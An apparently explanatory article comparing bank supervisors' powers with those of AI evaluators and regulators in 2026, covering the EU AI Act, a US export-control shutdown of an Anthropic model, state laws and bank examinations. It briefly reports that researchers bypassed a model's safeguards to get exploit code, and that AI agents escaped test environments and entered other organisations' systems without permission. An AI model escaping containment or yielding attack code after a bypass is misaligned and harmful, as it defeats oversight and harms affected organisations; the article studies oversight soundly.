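# Bank supervision and AI model evaluation: the powers supervisors have and AI evaluators lack

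## Bank supervisors, AI evaluators and the comparison between them

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of individual banks by public officials, who have the legal power to inspect each bank and require it to change. AI model evaluation is the structured testing of AI models, largely to find out whether they are dangerous. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, do most of this testing, and a few government offices and non-profit groups do some of it. Since 2025, several writers have proposed that governments oversee frontier developers roughly as they oversee banks.

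Bank supervision and AI evaluation differ most clearly in what happens after a problem comes to light. Suppose examiners, the officials who inspect a bank for its supervisor, find that the bank has lent heavily at fixed rates and that nobody on its board can say how much it would lose if interest rates rose. In the United States, they would normally write a matter requiring attention (MRA), a confidential finding that the supervisor expects the bank to correct. If the bank is slow to act, the supervisor can order it to fix the problem, forbid it to grow in the meantime and, in a bad enough case, remove the executives responsible. If losses use up the bank's capital before it fixes the problem, the authorities close it and sell or wind up what remains.

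Suppose an outside evaluator tests a model a few weeks before release and finds that the model will help a novice make a dangerous pathogen if the novice rephrases the request a few times. The evaluator tells the developer. It may also publish the result if its agreement with the developer allows, and a government evaluator can brief other officials. The developer then decides whether to delay release, repair the safeguards or release the model on schedule. Some other body may have legal powers over the developer, but the evaluator has none.

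### Regulation, supervision, examination and evaluation

Regulation means general rules that apply to every firm of a given type, such as the rule that a bank must fund a minimum share of its assets with its owners' money (its capital) rather than borrowing. Supervision is continuing oversight of a particular firm by officials who have rights to information and discretion to act on it. Two banks of the same size are subject to the same rules, but their supervisors may make different demands of them if one has a reckless trading desk and the other runs its payments on software from the 1980s.

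Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision by the same two elements, information and discretion. Supervisors read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question staff at every level, without first opening an investigation. Based on what they learn, they may give informal advice, ask for a change in business practice, delay a new product or begin formal enforcement. American law makes this discretion unusually wide, because a supervisor may act against an "unsafe or unsound practice" without showing that the bank broke any specific rule. Wills acknowledges that discretion is in tension with the rule of law, that firms cannot always tell what will satisfy their supervisor, and that officials may grow deferential towards an industry that could pay them far more.

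Governments claim this much latitude in banking because they end up carrying part of the risk. Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta, historians of American bank supervision, describe supervision as risk management that the state and the banks share unequally. Bankers control everyday risk, and the state cannot give up the remaining risk because it has more or less guaranteed that the financial system will survive. The state had to act on that guarantee in March 2023. Tarullo (2026) recounts that the first two bank failures of that spring raised such fear of contagion among mid-sized banks that the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the federal deposit insurer took extraordinary measures within days.

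An examination is a supervisor's inspection of a bank's books, controls and management. According to a commentary from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics, examinations are the core of the job because supervisors base nearly all their conclusions about a bank, and so nearly everything they tell it, on them. A team of up to a dozen people may spend six to twelve weeks on one, requesting documents, discussing what they mean and then requesting more. Supervisors watch the biggest banks almost continuously, even between examinations. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies (the parent companies that own banks).

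An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. To test its capabilities, evaluators might give the model a hacking exercise. To test its tendencies, they might give it a tedious task and an easy way to cheat. To test its safeguards, they might have skilled people try to talk it into giving help it should refuse.

Bank examiners study a firm, while AI evaluators mostly study a model. American examiners grade a bank's management separately, alongside its capital and earnings. An evaluator can measure how well a model writes malicious code without learning whether the developer's security staff are competent or whether the chief executive listens to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. That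 would bring AI law closer to banking law, in which licences and orders apply to the institution.

### Who supervises banks

In the United States, who supervises a bank depends on its charter, the public licence a firm needs to operate as a bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. States charter the rest, and a state agency and a federal agency share supervision of each one. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it has not. The Federal Reserve also supervises bank holding companies. The FDIC also insures deposits and takes charge of insured banks when they fail.

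Three federal agencies share bank supervision, an arrangement that probably no one would choose if designing the system from scratch. According to an essay in American Affairs, Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Federal Reserve under Franklin Roosevelt, tried to make the Fed the only federal bank supervisor and eventually said he would stay in office only if the president supported the plan.

Britain has a simpler arrangement. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises banks for soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority oversees how they treat customers and behave in markets. In the euro area, the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banking groups, a little over a hundred, while national authorities supervise the smaller banks under its general oversight. In Britain and the euro area, as in the United States, the officials who inspect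 a bank work for a body that can also give it orders.

### Who evaluates frontier models

Most evaluation happens inside the developers. They test models during training and before release, and they largely decide which results to publish.

The main American public evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and gave it its present name in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its current mandate. CAISSI is the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and it makes voluntary agreements with developers. It also leads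 unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. In addition, it must guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Agreements of this kind give the office real access to models. In 2026, while it was still CAISI, the office announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests both before and after a model's release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. NIST lists an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026.

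Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is the best-known private evaluator and measures how well models can carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research in London tests whether models deceive their users.

The founders of these bodies set them up to measure and inform, without a supervisor's powers, and the British government said from the start that its institute was not a regulator. One reason to begin this way was that in 2023 nobody knew how to test a model for most of the dangers in question, and an order to stop has to be based on a finding. Another is that a developer may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model to people who cannot punish it for what they find. Banks do give confidential information to officials who can punish them, but the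 law requires them to.

In 2026 the United States extended its voluntary approach to more AI testing. Koonin notes in a paper on AI regulation that a June executive order created a voluntary framework under which developers share models with federal evaluators. On 3 August the administration finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the White House was not yet ready to explain which metrics it would use or how it would report the results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October the White House and several leading developers issued a voluntary joint commitment on their responsibilities,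 which Londono (2026) welcomed in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation.

CAISSI also has more ordinary problems, with staffing and independence, that would remain even if Congress gave it every power the OCC has. In November 2026 the office was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). NIST does, however, have a draft guide to one kind of evaluation open for comment until February 2027. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISSI officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

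### Where the comparison comes from

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation would work and the stakes justify trusting officials with so much discretion. He argues that frontier AI meets both conditions.

Later discussion put more weight on the fact that supervisors monitor the largest banks continuously and keep the same staff with each bank long enough to know it well. The argument for copying this is that AI developers concentrate their safety tests around the release of new models. Some of the worst risks may come from internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, and an inspector who came only for releases would miss them.

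Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026) made the comparison for general readers in a *Wall Street Journal* commentary on 18 May 2026. Both teach at the Wharton School, and Conti-Brown also wrote with Vanatta on the history of bank supervision.

In April, Thomas (2026) made a related proposal for an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for American brokers under a government agency's supervision. By the end of July, Google had included this structure in its own policy framework, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he wanted such a body operating before the year ended.

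### Looking and acting

Comparing how AI evaluators and bank examiners inspect firms is easily confused with comparing their powers to act on what they find. Both come in from outside, depend on the firm's own staff for much of what they see, and write up their results. The examiner can demand a document, though, while the evaluator has to ask for it. Wider access and better tests would bring the evaluator closer to the examiner but would not give the evaluator the power to hold up a release.

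Comparing a public AI authority with a bank supervisor means comparing their powers to act. METR is the wrong body for this comparison because its role is like that of a bank's outside auditor, which cannot revoke the bank's charter. The relevant question is whether any public authority could halt a training run after reading METR's results. In most places, none could, or could do so only by stretching a law written for something else. The main exception is the European Union, where the AI Act lets the European Commission both evaluate general-purpose models and enforce rules against their developers.

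In banking, the distinction between inspection and enforcement seldom comes up, because one agency usually does both. An individual examiner has no more authority to shut a bank than an individual evaluator has to shut an AI company. But the examiner reports to an agency that can issue an order, and everyone involved knows it. That is probably a large part of why banks correct faults long before any order arrives. Wills makes the related point that firms cooperate because they know openness can lead to lighter supervision. The power to stop a release would not be enough without inspection, because an authority with nobody inside the company would have to rely on the developer's own account when deciding whether to use that power.

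Supervisors have many tools, most of them mild. Four of the strongest are the ones that AI evaluators most obviously lack.

| Power | Main form in US banking | What it might mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A cease-and-desist order, a legally enforceable order to stop a practice and repair its effects | Halting a training run, a release or an internal use of a model |
| Limit | An asset cap, which holds a bank's total assets below a stated level until it fixes named faults; also prompt corrective action, the statute that ties mandatory restrictions to falling capital ratios | A ceiling on computing power or on the number of users |
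| Remove | A removal and prohibition order, which takes a person out of a bank and bars that person from the industry | Dismissing an executive and keeping that person out of other AI companies |
| Close | Loss of the charter and receivership, in which a public authority takes over a failed bank and winds it up or sells it | Shutting the company and deciding who gets its models |

The strongest measures Wills names in his summary for an AI supervisor are delaying a deployment, requiring changes to a system and, in extreme cases, revoking a licence. All of these amount to stopping something or closing it down. He does not mention limiting a developer's growth or removing its managers.

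## What authorities can do to an AI developer in 2026

European Union law lets officials take a general-purpose AI model off the market. The United States has no such law, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to force a model offline worldwide for 18 days. California can fine a developer that breaks its own safety commitments, and New York will have a similar power from January 2027. Britain has a well-regarded public evaluator, but it has no legal powers.

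### The European Union

The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on "providers", the companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Almost all providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, guard against theft and report serious incidents. Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce these duties. The Commission does this through its AI Office, and its enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

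An inquiry normally starts with a request for documents. Under Article 91, as published by the European Commission, the Commission may demand the documentation a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It must give the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and state the fine for misleading answers. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand.

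The AI Office can also test the model itself. Article 92 allows this when the documents were not enough to settle whether the provider complies, or when the office needs to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office must first consult a board of member-state representatives. It can then demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and the developer would have no right to withhold the model from a private evaluator appointed this way.

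Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can require risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. A recall requires no such finding. It need only be "necessary and appropriate", though EU courts would also expect it to be proportionate. The provider can try to avoid a measure by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may then make those commitments binding and close the case.

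A provider also has a right to be heard. A recital of the Act gives AI providers the same procedural rights that manufacturers have under the EU's market surveillance regulation. Officials must state their exact grounds and give the provider at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores its requests. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €30 billion would risk a fine of up to €900 million. The Commission can also impose fines for breaking the Act's other rules, for withholding documents or access, or for failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. It must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine. The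 EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers apply more to products than to companies. If a developer kept selling a model after a recall, the penalty under the AI Act would be a fine. The Act gives the Commission no say over who runs the developer and no power to close it. The recall power also concerns models on the market, so it is poorly suited to a model that a company uses only internally.

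The first serious cases include four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents. The AI Office began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn, and lawyers immediately disputed whether the EU AI Act applied (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

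The dispute is about Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The companies' agents escaped during tests, so on a plain reading the Act would not cover incidents that involved unreleased models. One reply is that the Act separately requires providers to deal with systemic risks that arise from a model's *development*, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Another is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into a real company's servers has reached the real world. But the Act defines that phrase as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape does not easily fit that definition. The Commission's case is probably strongest for any model that was already on sale in Europe when the incident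 happened.

By 6 December the European Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The incidents at issue include intrusions at four firms, one of which is Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the companies win the argument about research, the Commission will be able to restrict a model only once it is released.

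### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would work with officials to choose those partners. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called this the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

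The order attaches no consequence to a bad result. A developer could submit a model, learn that the government considered it dangerous, and release it on the thirty-first day. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Because the benchmark concerns hacking, a model that was mediocre at cyberattacks but excellent at designing pathogens would not be covered.

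A standard clause near the end preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

### How the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, for the general public, with strong safeguards against helping hackers, and Mythos 5, for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks, with fewer safeguards. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and several private groups had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved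 the release.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including some from competitors, found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic was testing its own defence,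 but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. From then on the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

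An order that covered only foreigners therefore led to a complete shutdown. Export law gave Lutnick no obvious authority to cut off American customers in the United States. A developer that knew its customers' nationalities, as a bank generally must, could have kept serving the Americans.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department can send one without first consulting the public on a rule. It has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick also relied on a 2018 statutory power over emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never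 used the power before.

It is doubtful that the law reached that far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered every foreign national. A more basic problem is that the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers when someone abroad uses Fable 5. The user only sends a question and receives an answer. The department had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had held that merely potential access to a technology does not "release" it.

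The government might answer that a foreign company can collect a model's replies in bulk and use them to train a copy. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing, because the rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled programs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from one. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government's position. He thinks some of the model's answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology, although that would not easily justify a ban on all access. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

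Anthropic and the government talked almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Spencer Fane attributes that limit to a government request. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI had received no order like Anthropic's, but it may have complied because it had seen Anthropic spend two weeks offline.

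Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

### How the restriction compares with a supervisory order

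The letter had several features of a bank supervisor's order. It took effect at once, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and made the company change its product. Lutnick also relaxed the restrictions in stages. According to Spencer Fane, he recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed.

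Lutnick's letter set no usable standard. It referred to the risk that foreign military intelligence services might use the models but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The bank supervisors' standard, "unsafe or unsound practice", is also vague, but it has a long history of orders and court decisions behind it. Other developers could not have worked out from the Fable 5 case how serious a bypass had to be before the government would act. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass was enough, no frontier developer could release anything.

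In a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick which technical evaluations he had relied on, whether other public models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

The letter also gave Anthropic little notice, though banking law also allows quick action in emergencies. Ordinarily, an American bank regulator seeking a cease-and-desist order must serve written charges setting out the facts, and a hearing follows 30 to 60 days later. If it expects serious harm before then, it can issue a temporary order that binds the bank immediately. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend the order.

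A bank supervisor could also have acted on a Friday evening, but the bank would have received charges it could answer and had a quick route to a judge. Anthropic received a letter without specifics and, by its own account, only spoken evidence of the bypass. It could have sued, but the 2018 export control statute exempts most decisions under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. Spencer Fane notes that the letter ending the restrictions contained no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal if the department reimposes them.

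The conditions for release were as unclear as the standard. A bank under an order has a list of faults to correct and can ask the agency to lift the order once it has done so, but Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what would satisfy the government. The commitments it eventually made are broad, and their detailed terms remain secret.

Because of this lack of process, nobody could rule out a bad motive either. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. They may have had a good technical reason for treating Fable 5 differently, but they had not published a standard that anyone could use to check it.

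Government testers examined Fable 5 before its release, and the release went ahead. The shutdown followed a report from a private company. CAISI's publicly reported role was to test the safeguards afterwards, but Lutnick decided to lift the restriction. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted process for evaluating models and of proportionate remedies when tests find a problem. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute.

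### The White House accord and the task force

The administration's next major step was another voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of checks that the companies said frontier developers should have:

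- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and receives the reports

Large banks have much the same layers, but they also have a supervisor who checks whether the layers work and can act if they do not. The accord has no equivalent, and it provides no penalty if an auditor finds that a developer's controls are failing and the board does nothing. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

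In October, the leaders of the White House's new AI task force warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents or inadequate corrective action (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A bank examiner might give the same warning. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting. It commissioned a report on AI risk, and one of its leaders is to build a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents. The task force's 120-day clock runs out in mid-February 2027.

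### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, a subject most AI laws do not cover.

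The state attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish its plan, fails to follow it, misses a required report or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion earns that in less than 20 minutes, though penalties for several violations could add up. The Act does not let anyone in California stop a release, and a developer can comply with it by publishing a weak plan and following it.

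New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the rest close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. As in California, the attorney general brings the cases.

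Unlike California, New York put its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which charters and examines the state's banks and can take control of a failing one. The office can make rules, charge developers fees and publish an annual report. It does not have the department's banking powers, so it cannot order a developer to halt a model, remove an executive or take over the company. The location could still be useful because the office's staff will work alongside people who inspect institutions.

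Congress could also override both laws. In June the law firm Pillsbury noted that a bipartisan discussion draft would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI has no statute of its own. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch because Anthropic agreed, and it could not have ordered the company to delay the release.

Ministers have some general powers that could affect an AI company. For example, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets them block or unwind a takeover of a British AI developer on national security grounds. That gives them influence over who owns the company, but very little over what its models do. In June, British users lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision in Washington. No British authority had a comparable power to withdraw the model, or any power to restore access.

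### Existing powers by jurisdiction

The table covers powers over frontier developers under AI-specific law, plus the American use of export controls.

| Jurisdiction | Stop | Limit | Remove | Close | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Commission can require a provider to withdraw or recall a model from the EU market | Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU; no power to cap a developer's growth | None | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
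| United States, federal | No dedicated power; Commerce used export controls in June 2026, on a disputed legal basis | Same export controls, which Commerce eased for named Mythos 5 users | None | None | None under the June order or the September accord; criminal and civil penalties under export law |
| California | None | None | None | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | None | None | None | None | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
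| United Kingdom | None | None | None | None | None |

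## The right to look inside

American bank examiners have a legal right to read almost anything a bank has written down and to question the people who work there. AI evaluators mostly see what a developer has agreed to show them, and even the American government's 30-day early look at new models is voluntary.

### How a bank examination works

Federal law lets examiners make a "thorough examination" of an insured bank or its affiliates and requires them to write a full report on its condition, according to the text on CustomsMobile. Supervisors can also put people under oath and take testimony on anything to do with the bank's affairs or ownership, as Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021) sets out. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Because examiners have these powers behind them, they seldom need to threaten anyone to get records.

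The law also requires a full on-site examination of each insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is small and healthy. In September 2026 the agencies doubled the size limit for the longer cycle to $6 billion of assets (Gayed, 2026, *The Bank Exam Cycle Just Doubled. The Risk Test Did Not*). To qualify, a bank below that size must still pass the existing tests on capital, management and past enforcement. The agencies estimated that up to 188 community banks might qualify (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*).

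Supervisors can also examine a single subject, such as how a bank measures its exposure to interest rates. They first send the bank a letter announcing the examination and asking for documents, then write a memo on what they want to find out and how. Next they read documents, conduct interviews and run tests, sometimes checking individual transactions against the bank's own policies. Colleagues and managers review their conclusions before the team presents them to the bank at a meeting and sends a formal report. Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017) describe this process at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*. They add that supervisors often prefer a less formal inquiry, because an examination can take much longer to start and finish.

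### Teams that stay with one bank

Supervisors examine a small bank once a year, while each of the largest banks has a dedicated team that follows it all year. In 2014 the New York Fed's teams for the largest firms had between 8 and 21 members, with an average of 12. An average of nine risk specialists worked alongside each team on subjects such as credit, liquidity and the bank's own mathematical models.

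Each team divides the work of supervising the bank among its members. A senior officer deals with the chief executive and the board. Financial analysts follow earnings and capital and talk regularly to the chief financial officer. Other members follow particular lines of business, or matters such as staff bonuses and the bank's plans for its own failure.

Much of the work is reading and talking. Teams can request any report the bank produces, and they receive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly ones. They pay special attention to reports for senior managers and the board, because these show how much the people in charge know. In meetings they ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often put the same question to several people, since conflicting answers can be a sign of trouble. This only works if the supervisor can choose whom to ask.

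The supervisor also chooses what to examine. Each year the team identifies the bank's main risks and plans which to study, without showing the bank the plan. But Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC until February 2025, wrote in the Systemic Risk Centre commentary that inertia plays a big role in planning and that most priorities carry over from the previous cycle. Teams also receive far more material than they can study closely. They look mainly for changes, and so rely partly on the bank's own summaries.

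Until about a decade ago, the New York Fed's teams had offices inside the banks. They spent roughly 90% of their hours there in the ten years before 2014, but only 55% in 2014, because by then they could reach the banks' systems remotely. The Fed moved them to its own offices partly to keep them independent. It also usually makes team members change banks at least every five years, so that they are less likely to adopt the bank's point of view. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Fed is now reorganising its supervisors into five regions, so these figures may be out of date.

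### The CAMELS rating

Examiners grade a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on six components. The grades are called CAMELS ratings, after the components' initials.

| Component | What examiners judge |
|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | Whether the bank has enough of its owners' money to absorb losses, given the risks it takes |
| Asset quality | How likely borrowers are to repay, and whether the bank has set enough aside for those who will not |
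| Management | Whether the board and executives understand the bank's risks and control them |
| Earnings | Whether profits are large and steady enough to support the bank |
| Liquidity | Whether the bank can meet withdrawals and other payments without selling assets at a heavy loss |
| Sensitivity to market risk | How much a change in interest rates or other market prices could cost the bank |

A bank would probably get poor grades for both market risk and management if it lent heavily at fixed rates without working out what a rate rise would cost it.

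Examiners also give the bank an overall, or composite, rating. Under the existing rules, they are to give management "special consideration" rather than simply average the components, as Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) explains. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) reports that supervisory data from 2000 to 2025 suggest the management grade influenced the composite more than any other component did.

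A bank rated 3 or worse pays more for deposit insurance and may face enforcement. It will find it harder to make acquisitions or open branches in other states, and it loses access to fast-track approval of its applications. The rating can also restrict its parent company. Some bank holding companies have a status that lets them carry on a wide range of financial business, but they can use it fully only if their banks score 2 or better for both management and the composite. If a profitable bank with plenty of capital falls from 2 to 3 on management alone, its parent can lose the freedom to buy other financial companies.

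AI developers face nothing similar. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes letter grades for their safety practices, but it relies on public information and questionnaires, and a bad grade has no legal consequences.

American supervisors are now reducing the weight they put on management. On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC, the council where the agencies agree on common examination standards, announced the first comprehensive revision of CAMELS in 30 years (FFIEC, 2026). The revision keeps the six components but concentrates on factors that materially affect a bank's finances and risks. Each agency must still adopt it, and OCC examiners will use the old system until the OCC does, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

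The version the council proposed in May would generally have required a material financial risk before an examiner could give management a 3. It would also have stopped examiners from grading management's response to supervisors' criticisms. Supporters argued that examiners had come to use the management grade as a catch-all, punishing banks a second time for faults already counted elsewhere. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, objected that less scrutiny of management would cause supervisors to miss clear signs of future problems. Some public commenters similarly objected that financial damage shows up late, whereas a good examiner can see it coming.

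It is hard to tell from the grades who is right. In November 2025 the Fed revised its separate rating system for large bank holding companies. Campbell (2026) reported in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* that by the following June the Fed considered about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets well managed, a sharp rise from 2024. Some of that rise presumably comes from the new criteria rather than from better managers.

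### Secrecy

Supervisors keep almost all of this confidential. In August 2026 the OCC proposed a definition of "confidential supervisory information" that covers examination reports, letters between the supervisor and the bank, investigation files and the agency's internal memos, according to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026). A bank generally may not publish its own CAMELS rating, even a good one.

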